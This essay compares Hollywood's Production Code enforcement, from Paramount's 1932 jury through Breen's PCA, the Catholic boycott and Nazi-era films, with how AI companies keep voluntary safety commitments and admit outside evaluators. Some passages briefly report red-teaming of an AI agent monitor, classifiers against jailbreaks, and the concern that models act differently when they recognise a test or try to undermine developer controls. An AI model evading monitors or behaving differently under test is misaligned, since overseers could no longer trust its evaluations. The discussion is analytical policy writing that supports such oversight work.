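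TCM's account of *A Farewell to Arms* draws on the association's files. Filming began in July 1932. Association officials discussed the script several times with Harold Hurley, a Paramount executive, and raised two main problems, the childbirth and the portrayal of the Italian army. Paramount consulted the Italian embassy about the army's portrayal. Hemingway had described a humiliating retreat in which the army shot its own officers, and the studio learned that Mussolini's government would keep such a film out of Italy. Paramount removed the references to official incompetence and had the war end in a glorious victory.

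Paramount was much less willing to compromise on the childbirth scene. In early December the association's staff still found that scene, and an earlier seduction, in violation of the Code. The studio had by then spent nearly $800,000 on the film, and the New York premiere was days away when Hurley chose to take the dispute to the jury.

The jury watched the film on 7 December, the day before the premiere. Its members included Schenck, Carl Laemmle Jr. of Universal, Sol Wurtzel of Fox, Hurley, and Paramount's own head of production, Emanuel Cohen. They decided that the childbirth sequence did not violate the Code "because of the greatness of [the] picture" and the quality of its direction, although the clause contained no exception for great pictures.

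Hays did not accept this. On 10 December, when the film was already showing, he wrote to Adolph Zukor, the head of Paramount, that the scene directly violated the Code, whatever the film's merits. He asked Zukor to remove the footage of the birth or face an appeal to the association's board. Four days later Zukor reported several changes to the scene, including to the references to labour pains and gas and to the nurse's groaning and bleeding. The association then approved the film. Censors in Australia and British Columbia rejected it.

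The film also shows how weak compensating moral value could be. In an article for TCM, the critic Glenn Erickson writes that the producer met some of the reviewers' objections by emphasising that the nurse's friend disapproves. But the friend never reports the couple and eventually sympathises with them. The reviewers soon told studios that one disapproving character was not enough.

Here the exact clause had some effect, since it gave Hays something definite to hold Paramount to after the jury had let the film through. The clause stayed in force until December 1956, according to the dated edition of the text in *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*. In this case, though, it produced only a partial cut, after the premiere, and only because Hays bypassed the studio and went to its owners in New York. The Italian government could close a market, so it got more of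 what it wanted before the film opened.

### Whether the years before 1934 were lawless

Maltby finds that the SRC became steadily stricter from 1930 to 1934. The association's files, which opened to scholars in the 1980s, contain film-by-film negotiations over scripts. Many popular accounts say the Code existed only on paper in those years, which he regards as a myth. Reason's *A Code Is Born*, for example, describes gangsters and "wisecracking dames" running wild through "lawless territory".

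The rules tightened several times before 1934. In September 1931 the association began requiring studios to submit scripts and finished films, and let the SRC appeal the producers' jury's decisions to the association's board. The producers also agreed to stop making gangster films. Howard Hughes had to rework *Scarface* four times before the association and New York's censors passed it in May 1932. In March 1933, with much of the industry close to bankruptcy and a new US president in office, Hays persuaded the board to promise stricter enforcement. One studio official noticed that the wording of the SRC's letters had changed from "it is recommended" to "it is inadmissible". Warner Bros. had to revise *Baby Face* before release, and Paramount had to do the same with *The Story of Temple Drake*.

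Maltby also objects that the older histories relied on about 25 films, roughly 1% of what Hollywood made in those years. BFI's *Pre-Code*, which celebrates the Warner Bros. films of the period, concedes that the famous ones were a distinct minority of the studio's output. The industry had its own reason to tell the story this way, because making the films before 1934 look worse made that year's reform look more impressive.

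He is persuasive about the negotiations. Public censors made 30 to 50% fewer cuts because of the Code, even though they were becoming stricter. This seems like especially strong evidence, since a code that the studios simply ignored would not have had that effect.

His argument about the sample is weaker. He himself estimates that the list of films critics now call "pre-Code" is perhaps ten times as long, which would make it about a tenth of the total. In September 1932 Joy, who was responsible for the rules, reported to Hays that 24 of the 111 films then in production, more than a fifth, were about illicit sex. He described them as among the most prominent.

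Maltby also argues that policy did not fundamentally change in July 1934, and that the differences between early and late 1930s films came about gradually. This is probably right about the films' content, but it understates the change in who had the final say over it. As late as March 1934, a jury of a few producers could overrule the association's reviewers on *Bottoms Up*. Joseph Breen, who by then ran the SRC in all but name, thought the jury so damaging that he and Quigley were determined to abolish it. The SRC had real influence from the start and gained more each year, but a studio that cared enough about a scene could often keep it.

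The SRC became stricter because the association tightened the rules under outside pressure, not because its staff grew better at persuading. The association did so in 1931, after protests over gangster films had led many towns to set up censorship boards, and again in 1933, when it feared hostile federal laws.

### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House AI commitments, including the eight that joined in September 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

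They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its model misbehave, or whether it paid people who reported flaws. A company got a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole group settled the disagreements.

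The average was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

Results for particular promises varied more:

- All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which is also what a company would put in an advertisement.
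- The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92.2%, but half the companies made no such models and got the points automatically. The other half still averaged 83.9%.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.
- Eleven companies got nothing for protecting their model weights from theft. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The individual scores it reports fit only the lower figure.

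The study measures what companies disclose, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish the evidence it looked for. So the low score for weight security does not show that eleven companies left their weights unprotected. The high scores may not reflect the commitments either, because many companies might have done the same things without promising anything. The first signatories included the leading developers, which already had safety teams and regularly published research.

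The researchers had the same difficulty with wording as Joy. The two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their judgments, and the paper attributes much of this to ambiguous commitments. It is fairly easy to establish whether a company offers bounties for reporting flaws, but much harder to establish whether it "empowers" its trust and safety team. Only Google and Inflection got the point for that. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

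Public censors kept cutting films after 1930, so Hollywood's trade association could count the cuts to see whether the Code was working. No public body keeps a comparable count of AI companies' mistakes, and outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

### Late reports and the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the commitments.

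These failures differed in size. Mistral had published no framework. Meta had published one, and xAI had published a draft that applied only to future models. xAI promised in the draft to publish a final version within three months, but took six. A count of published frameworks would credit Meta and xAI in full, even though neither kept the whole promise, so the count of twelve probably overstates how well the companies kept the promises they made at Seoul.

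Safety reports on particular models have also come late or not at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model, a short model card, about three weeks later. It said the first release had been experimental. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

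OpenAI's explanation may well have been correct, and it shows how much a commitment depends on its definitions. The White House commitments originally covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The company is usually the first, and sometimes the only one, to know whether a model meets that description. Calling a model "experimental" or "not frontier" can exempt it, much as "greatness" gave Paramount's jury a reason to exempt a film, but the AI company does not need to persuade a jury.

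In February 2026, the Midas Project's staff argued that OpenAI had broken California's new law, SB 53, by not following its own framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to be treated as High for cyberattacks. The staff said that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its instructions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, but it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Under SB 53, such an ambiguity can become a legal question, whereas Hollywood in 1932 would have settled it informally.

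### When a framework changed a release

There is also good evidence that companies have done expensive things because their frameworks required them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections that no earlier Claude model had needed. Anthropic's tests had not shown that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, but the company could not rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. Its policy allowed it to apply the stronger protections as a precaution.

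To protect the model's weights from theft, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, so that a thief would need longer to copy them and staff would have more time to notice. To prevent misuse, it used separate AI models, called classifiers, to check conversations as they happened and block help with such weapons. In tests that Anthropic's researchers had published that January, an early version of the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. A company in a price war does not take on that kind of expense for show. A week before the release, though, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered some attacks by its own employees.

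OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that could use a web browser and carry out tasks on its own. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the product could help a novice make a biological weapon, but treated it as High. It added a system to monitor conversations about biology, which could lead to users being banned. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI delayed full access for outside software developers and redirected some risky-looking requests to a less capable model. It later followed the same pattern with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, adding more safeguards in response to a rating and then releasing the model.

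Anthropic made the most restrictive decision in April 2026, when it withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain gain in finding them. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

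This decision cost Anthropic sales, at least for two months. But the company said at the time that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it, so the policy would not have stopped Anthropic's leaders if they had judged the risk differently. Mythos is therefore good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a model voluntarily, but not that a written framework will make it do so.

Where a framework did change something, it had linked a particular kind of danger to particular safeguards before the company knew how the model would perform. Both companies also acted on uncertain test results, though they could have waited for proof. Paramount's jury, by contrast, made an exception to a clause that allowed none.

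### The nearest stage in Hollywood's history

The AI record looks most like the SRC years, and more like 1932 than 1930. The written rules affect what companies release, and companies spend substantial money following them. They keep some promises well and others badly, and the company with a product to sell usually makes the final decision about whether it has done enough.

AI companies are at an earlier stage than the studios were in checking compliance. Joy worked for the association, read scripts from competing studios and could tell Hays when a studio ignored him. At an AI company, the people who apply the framework are its own employees, and the public may never learn that its leaders overruled them. The AI companies are ahead in legal enforcement, because California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, whereas no state could fine Warner Bros. for breaking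 the Production Code.

The changes due under the White House Accord in December 2026 and January 2027 resemble those of September 1931, when the studios had to start submitting every script and reviewers saw much more than before. But the producers' jury stayed in place, and fifteen months later it approved *A Farewell to Arms*. The six AI companies are now supposed to let outside auditors examine their controls. The accord likewise adds people who can examine a company's decision but gives none of them the power to stop a release.

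## Enforcement through review and theatres

From July 1934 Hollywood's reviewers could stop a release, though the Code's wording hardly changed. The association abolished the producers' jury, and Joseph Breen's new office, the PCA, could refuse a film a seal. The seal mattered because five of the studios owned the theatres where films earned most of their money, and they had agreed not to show anything without one.

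### From script to seal

Studios usually came to the PCA before spending much money on a film. A studio might send a novel it was thinking of buying, then an outline, then several drafts of the script. Under Breen, studios had to submit every screenplay, according to the Margaret Herrick Library's *Production Code Administration records*, a guide to the office's files. Breen had perhaps ten reviewers, who handled short films and roughly 500 features a year, about as many features as Jason Joy had faced. Producers paid a fee for each film, and companies outside the association could also submit films.

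The reviewers discussed each script with Breen, who then wrote to the studio about two kinds of problem. The studio had to change any details that violated the Code if it wanted a seal, but it could keep those that were only likely to trouble state or foreign censors, at its own risk. Maltby quotes a letter of August 1939 to Harry Cohn, the head of Columbia, about the script that became *His Girl Friday*. With a few exceptions, Breen found it acceptable under the Code and "reasonably free" of likely trouble with public censors. One exception concerned material that he warned the British board would not approve.

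Then the two sides negotiated. The writers might cut a line, reword it or argue that Breen had misread it, and his reviewers often suggested a replacement. The reviewers responded to each new draft with another letter, and they also checked song lyrics and photographs of costumes.

The reviewers also watched the finished film, since an actor's tone or a camera angle could make an innocent line suggestive. Breen routinely reminded studios in his letters that his final judgment depended on the finished film. If he approved it, the film received a numbered certificate and carried the seal in its opening titles. If he refused, the studio could cut or reshoot scenes, or appeal to the association's board in New York.

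The board consisted mainly of the heads of the member companies. Unlike the producers on the old jury, they also had to think about bankers, theatre managers and politicians. They seldom overruled Breen, but in 1939 the producer David O. Selznick appealed to keep the word "damn" in the last scene of *Gone with the Wind*. The board let him keep it and amended the profanity clause to allow such exceptions.

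### How Casablanca got its seal

In May 1942 Warner Bros. began sending the PCA the script of *Casablanca* in parts, because the writers had not finished it. In the story, Rick, an American who runs a nightclub in Morocco, again meets Ilsa, with whom he had an affair in Paris. She has arrived with her husband, Victor Laszlo, a Resistance leader fleeing the Germans. The couple need exit visas, which the local police captain, Renault, grants to women in return for sex.

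On 19 May, six days before filming began, Breen wrote to Jack Warner that he could not approve the suggestion that Renault made a practice of seducing these women, and listed lines that gave this impression. He also objected that Ilsa had been married throughout her affair with Rick, and asked the studio to delete her line saying so.

In June Breen turned to the scene in which Ilsa comes to Rick's apartment at night. The script faded out on the couple, which audiences understood to mean that they slept together. He suggested replacing the fade-out with a dissolve, in which one shot blends into the next, and showing no bed or couch in the scene that followed.

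Most of the story survived. The film only hints at Renault's trade in visas, most clearly when a young wife asks Rick whether the captain keeps his word. Ilsa still tells Rick that she was married when she knew him in Paris, but the film explains that she had believed Laszlo was dead. In the apartment, Rick and Ilsa's embrace dissolves to the airport's searchlight and then to Rick smoking at his window, which lets viewers decide how much time has passed.

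The PCA passed the finished film without an appeal, and it opened in New York on 26 November. Warner Bros. had heard Breen's objections early enough to meet many of them by rewriting the script, whereas ten years earlier Paramount was still arguing over *A Farewell to Arms* when that film was finished.

### Why studios needed the seal

Theatre ownership explains producers' compliance from 1934 better than the "ready disposition to conform" described in the association's own account, in *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*. The same producers had shown little of that disposition before 1934.

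The courts counted those theatres in *United States v. Paramount Pictures*, the antitrust case that the Supreme Court decided in 1948. Paramount, Warner Bros., Fox, RKO and Loew's (which owned Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer) had interests in 3,137 of the country's 18,076 theatres in 1945, or about 17%. But they had interests in a far larger share of the first-run theatres, which showed films before other theatres could. In the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people, at least 70% of first-run theatres had ties to at least one of the five companies, and 38 of those cities had no independent first-run theatre. In cities of 25,000 to 100,000 people, the five had interests in about 60% of first-run theatres.

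A simple calculation shows why a producer would give way. Suppose a film with a seal would earn 100, and the scenes Breen wants removed would raise its takings by a quarter wherever it plays. Without a seal it loses half its market, so it earns 50 × 1.25 = 62.5, and the producer is better off removing the scenes. More generally, if a film without a seal loses a share *s* of its market, and the forbidden scenes raise its takings elsewhere by a fraction *g*, the producer does better to obey when

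(1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) < 1.

If *g* is 25%, that holds when *s* is above 20%. The figures are invented, but they show that the big studios could enforce the Code without owning most theatres, as long as they owned enough of the valuable ones.

Independent producers faced the same pressure when they looked for financing. Banks usually lent against a distribution contract, and the large distributors wanted films they could place in the large theatres.

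Theatre owners also lost little by refusing a film without a seal. Their own studios supplied plenty of films, and the one they turned away usually belonged to a competitor. They therefore had a commercial reason to keep the agreement, which also helps explain why government lawyers distrusted such arrangements.

Members of the association had agreed among themselves to a $25,000 fine for producing, distributing or showing a film without a seal. Popular accounts often give this as the main penalty, but it applied only to members, and for nearly twenty years the big studios gave the association little occasion to use it. In 1942, with the antitrust suit pending, the association appears to have dropped the penalty for showing such films but kept the rest into the 1950s. After RKO opened *The French Line* without a seal in December 1953, the press reported that the association had fined the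 company $25,000. It is doubtful that RKO ever paid. The fine was also small, about 3% of what Paramount had spent on *A Farewell to Arms*.

Some distributors never wanted a seal. Low-budget exploitation companies sold films about drugs, venereal disease and nudism, often presenting them as education. Kroger Babb took *Mom and Dad* (1945), which included footage of a birth, from town to town and showed it to men and women separately. He had to deal with local censors and the police, but the PCA had no power over him because he could make money without the big studios' theatres.

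A voluntary code can therefore bind even reluctant companies if the firms behind it control something every seller needs. This works much better if those firms lose little by refusing to supply it.

### Possible control points in AI

**Chips.** Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia's main competitors, including Google, so it may be in a stronger position than Nvidia. Since 2022 the American government has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, which shows that chips can be withheld, but it did so for national security reasons, regardless of the Chinese developers' safety records. No chip company is publicly known to have refused to supply a developer for breaking a safety commitment, and one that did would be turning away one of its largest customers.

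**Cloud computing.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google most closely resemble the five big studios, because they own the data centers where other companies train and run models and also develop their own. Amazon and Microsoft have each cut off a customer before, though neither customer was a frontier AI developer. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 over violent posts, and Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit in September 2025 after reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance.

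A cloud company would have much more to lose by cutting off OpenAI or Anthropic than Warner Bros. had by turning away an independent film, since Warner Bros. could fill its theatres with something else. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future business, and it could not easily replace a customer of that size. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and rent computing power to it.

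**Government purchasing.** In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for American federal agencies, reportedly dropped xAI from a group of AI suppliers it was about to announce, but signed an agreement with the company in September. This is the closest example of a buyer withholding business over a safety failure.

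The government has also used its buying power against a company's restrictions. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the government in court. A buyer this large can influence what companies promise, but it may want fewer safeguards.

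**Large customers.** Banks, software companies and manufacturers buy access to models, but no small group of them controls the market. They tend to act over risks to themselves. Samsung banned staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools in 2023 after employees put confidential code into ChatGPT. A developer that loses one customer over a broken safety promise still has thousands of others, so many customers would need to adopt the same requirement to put pressure on it.

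An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that failed a safety audit. American fire insurers did something similar when they supported the electrical testing laboratory now called UL. So far, large insurers have mostly tried to avoid AI risks. In 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded claims involving AI. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company does link insurance to an audit, but its standard is mainly for companies that sell AI agents to businesses. A frontier developer with enough money can also carry much of the risk itself.

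The cloud companies look like the strongest candidates, because a developer cannot easily replace a large data center. To use that power as the studios did, they would have to agree on a standard and refuse service to developers that some of them have invested in. Such an agreement among competitors would also invite an antitrust suit.

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have the same difficulty. It is based on FINRA, which can expel a brokerage firm, and American law generally requires firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA. A private AI body could publish standards and criticise members, but to keep a model off the market it would need a law, or cloud companies and customers that insisted on its approval.

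### Testing before release

Several kinds of reviewer now examine AI models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models by agreement with the companies, but neither can legally block a release. The European Commission has more formal power. Since August 2026 it has been able to act against general-purpose models that break the AI Act, including by requiring a company to withdraw a model from the European market, though it does not approve models in advance.

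OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, in 2023. For GPT-5 it arranged tests of hacking, deception, planning for laboratory work and working alone for long periods. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said it had worked with the British and American institutes and had given outside assessors both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. METR's *Updates* list pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. Separately, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses.

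Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues against this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do serious damage inside a company before anyone else uses it, and the Hugging Face breach arose well before a final test could have caught it. Much also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot judge from the model alone. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo wants to see a model during training for much the same reason that Breen wanted to see a script before filming.

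### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators should be able to observe a model during training, follow the company's decisions about it and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. But the industry does not yet have standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, or a settled way to pay them.

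METR began working inside Anthropic in October, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for its own pilot:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls.
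- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the company's own tests for deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* makes clear that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

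Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The published terms of three of these arrangements differ from the PCA's in almost every respect:

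| Reviewer | What it can see | What it can publish | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, from 1934 | Scripts and finished films from all member companies | Its letters to studios stayed private | Yes, by refusing the seal |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access, including non-public data | Its conclusions, though Anthropic can remove non-public information | None announced |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some of the staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information | None announced |
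| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and selected tests, for six weeks | A report on released models only | None announced |

The restrictions on talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. None can read the internal Slack channels where staff discuss their work. If Apollo's evaluators are approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, they must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

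Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is a useful protection, but readers would still not know what the employee had said.

METR's first results from Anthropic show what evaluators can do under better terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July had been low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, when it judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of how staff used the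 models.

Public disagreement of this kind is more transparent than anything the PCA offered. Audiences saw only a seal, not what Breen had objected to or how he and the studio had settled it. METR can say publicly that Anthropic may have misjudged a threshold, but it cannot reclassify the model or hold back its release.

An outside evaluator cannot always show its evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could be dangerous, but readers must still take much of the assessment on trust.

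OpenAI's arrangement includes one indirect way to stop a release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The evaluators would have to persuade the committee, whose members sit on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. The PCA was not independent of the studios either, but a studio that wanted to overturn Breen's refusal had to persuade a board on which its competitors also sat.

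Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require embedded evaluators and let the government block risky training. A developer could then no longer end the arrangement when it disliked the findings, and the government could act on them.

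## Who influenced the enforcers

The studios owned the PCA, but they gave it real power only after Catholic bishops threatened their ticket sales. Southern censors and foreign governments also influenced what reached the screen, usually because a studio had sales to lose. Campaigners, companies and governments are also trying to influence AI safety rules, though so far the American government has pushed much harder than any campaigner.

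### The Catholic boycott of 1934

By 1933 Father Lord considered the Code he had helped write a failure. That October Archbishop Amleto Cicognani, the Pope's representative in the United States, called on Catholics to campaign for "the purification of the cinema". Martin Quigley and Joseph Breen appear to have supplied him with that passage. The American bishops then formed a committee on films under John McNicholas, the archbishop of Cincinnati. The committee launched the Legion of Decency in April 1934.

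Members pledged to stay away from films that offended "decency and Christian morality". Protestant groups supported the campaign, and an Episcopal magazine printed the pledge for its own readers. Estimates of how many people signed that year range from about five million to eleven million. These figures came largely from the Church, and many people took the pledge alongside their neighbours. The totals are therefore better evidence of the Church's reach than of how many people gave up films.

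The country had about 20 million Catholics, roughly a sixth of the population, and many lived in the northern cities where the big studios had their best theatres. If every Catholic had avoided a condemned film, it would have lost about a sixth of its market. By the earlier calculation, the producer would have done better to cut the objectionable scenes unless they raised takings elsewhere by at least 20%. But Catholics never all obeyed, and in some places condemning a film drew people to it.

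The campaign hit hardest in Philadelphia. In May 1934 Cardinal Dennis Dougherty told Catholics there to stay away from all films, whatever their content. Warner Bros. owned many of the city's theatres, and by some reports business fell by as much as 40%. Breen later said that Harry Warner, the company's president, wept at a meeting and begged for someone to rescue him. Breen may have exaggerated, since he liked a good story and this one flattered him, but the studios did act quickly.

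On 13 June the association's board agreed to abolish the producers' jury and set up the PCA. A week later Quigley and Breen explained the plan to the bishops in Cincinnati, who accepted it. The Legion carried on, rating films from A to C, with C meaning "condemned".

Many Protestant reformers wanted a federal law against block booking, which would have changed how the studios made their money. Catholic leaders mostly distrusted federal censorship and were content for the industry to enforce its own Code. Hays could therefore satisfy the bishops, his most dangerous critics, and weaken the case for a law without changing how the studios did business.

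### Breen between the Church and the studios

Breen was an Irish Catholic from Philadelphia who had worked as a reporter and handled publicity for a large Catholic congress in Chicago in 1926. By 1931 he was working for Hays. In 1933 and 1934 he helped to organise the pressure on the association while he was working for it, and he then ran the office that the association created in response.

This gave him unusual leverage. He could warn a studio about the bishops and assure the bishops that a fellow Catholic was reading the scripts. But the association paid him, and its members needed several hundred films a year. If he had refused too many, theatres would have run short of films, so he spent most of his time making stories acceptable, as he did with *Casablanca*.

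The Legion could still reject a film he had approved. In 1941 the PCA gave a seal to Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer's *Two-Faced Woman*, in which a wife poses as her own twin sister and her husband pursues the "sister". The Legion condemned it. The studio withdrew the film and added a scene in which the husband discovers early on that the "sister" is his wife. The Legion then gave the film a better rating.

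Breen also protected the studios from trouble that had nothing to do with Catholic morality. The Code had no clause on strikes, but when the coal industry complained about *Black Fury* (1935), a film Warner Bros. was preparing about a coal miners' strike, Breen pressed for changes. In the finished film, a crooked detective agency stirs up the strike for profit, so the mine owners and union leaders get relatively little blame.

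### Race and homosexuality

The Code's ban on sexual relationships between black and white people came from the 1927 list. Catholic teaching did not forbid interracial marriage, but about thirty states did, and studios wanted to sell films in all of them.

In March 1934 Breen's staff objected to Universal's *Imitation of Life*, in which a light-skinned black woman passes as white. The story contained no interracial relationship, but the staff reasoned that her appearance implied one among her ancestors, so the film still raised the forbidden subject. They also objected to a scene in which a mob nearly lynches a young black man. The film came out that November without the lynching scene and with a line explaining that the woman's father had also been light-skinned.

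Southern censors went further than the Code. Lloyd Binford, who ran the Memphis board, cut or banned films that showed black and white people as social equals. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer filmed many of Lena Horne's songs as separate scenes so that theatres could remove them without spoiling the plot, although the PCA did not demand this. A few local officials could change what a studio filmed for the whole country if the studio expected to lose money by ignoring them.

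The clause against "sex perversion or any inference of it" also came from the 1927 list, but studios had treated it as advice. *Call Her Savage* (1932), for example, included a bar with effeminate singing waiters. The Catholic campaign made a clear difference here, because Breen enforced the clause.

Samuel Goldwyn bought *The Children's Hour*, Lillian Hellman's play about two teachers whose lives collapse after a pupil accuses them of being lovers. The association would not even let him use the title. In the film, *These Three* (1936), the pupil accuses one teacher of sleeping with the other's fiancé. RKO adapted *Crossfire* (1947), one of Hollywood's first serious treatments of antisemitism, from a novel about the murder of a gay man. The studio replaced the novel's homophobia with antisemitism by making the victim Jewish.

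### Films about Nazi Germany

The Code required studios to represent the history, institutions and people of other nations "fairly". From 1933 Georg Gyssling, the German consul in Los Angeles, complained to the association about films that he thought broke this rule. He also had the backing of a German law that let his government shut out all of a company's films if the company made one, anywhere in the world, that Germany considered hostile.

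In 1933 Hays's association discouraged the makers of *The Mad Dog of Europe*, a planned film about Hitler's persecution of the Jews, and the film was never made. Breen argued that many Americans were pro-German or antisemitic, and that people would accuse Jews in the industry of using films as propaganda.

In 1936 Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer planned to film *It Can't Happen Here*, Sinclair Lewis's novel about a fascist takeover of the United States. Breen asked for about sixty changes and warned that more would follow, and the studio dropped the project. Two years later he urged the same studio to remove any suggestion of Nazi violence from *Three Comrades*, and it made changes after showing Gyssling the film.

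Then Warner Bros. made *Confessions of a Nazi Spy* (1939), based on a recent trial of German agents in New York. Gyssling protested, and one of Breen's reviewers thought the film was unfair to Hitler, but Breen approved it. The rule had not changed, but Warner Bros. had stopped doing business in Germany in 1934, and the trial gave Breen evidence that the portrayal was accurate.

Historians disagree about why Hollywood held back for so long. In *The Collaboration* (2013), Ben Urwand argues that studio heads worked with the Nazi government to protect their German sales. In *Hollywood and Hitler* (2013), Thomas Doherty sees the studio heads as timid businessmen who misjudged a new kind of regime, and he thinks "collaboration" is the wrong word for trade in peacetime. Historians also disagree about Breen, who called the Jews of Hollywood "the scum of the earth" in letters of the early 1930s.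 Doherty stresses that Breen publicly opposed antisemitism later in the decade.

The commercial explanation seems strongest because it accounts for which studio moved first, which Breen's prejudice does not. But Breen did give executives who already feared an antisemitic backlash another reason to avoid the subject, and his private views can't have made him eager to see films about it.

### Whether the seal protected the big studios

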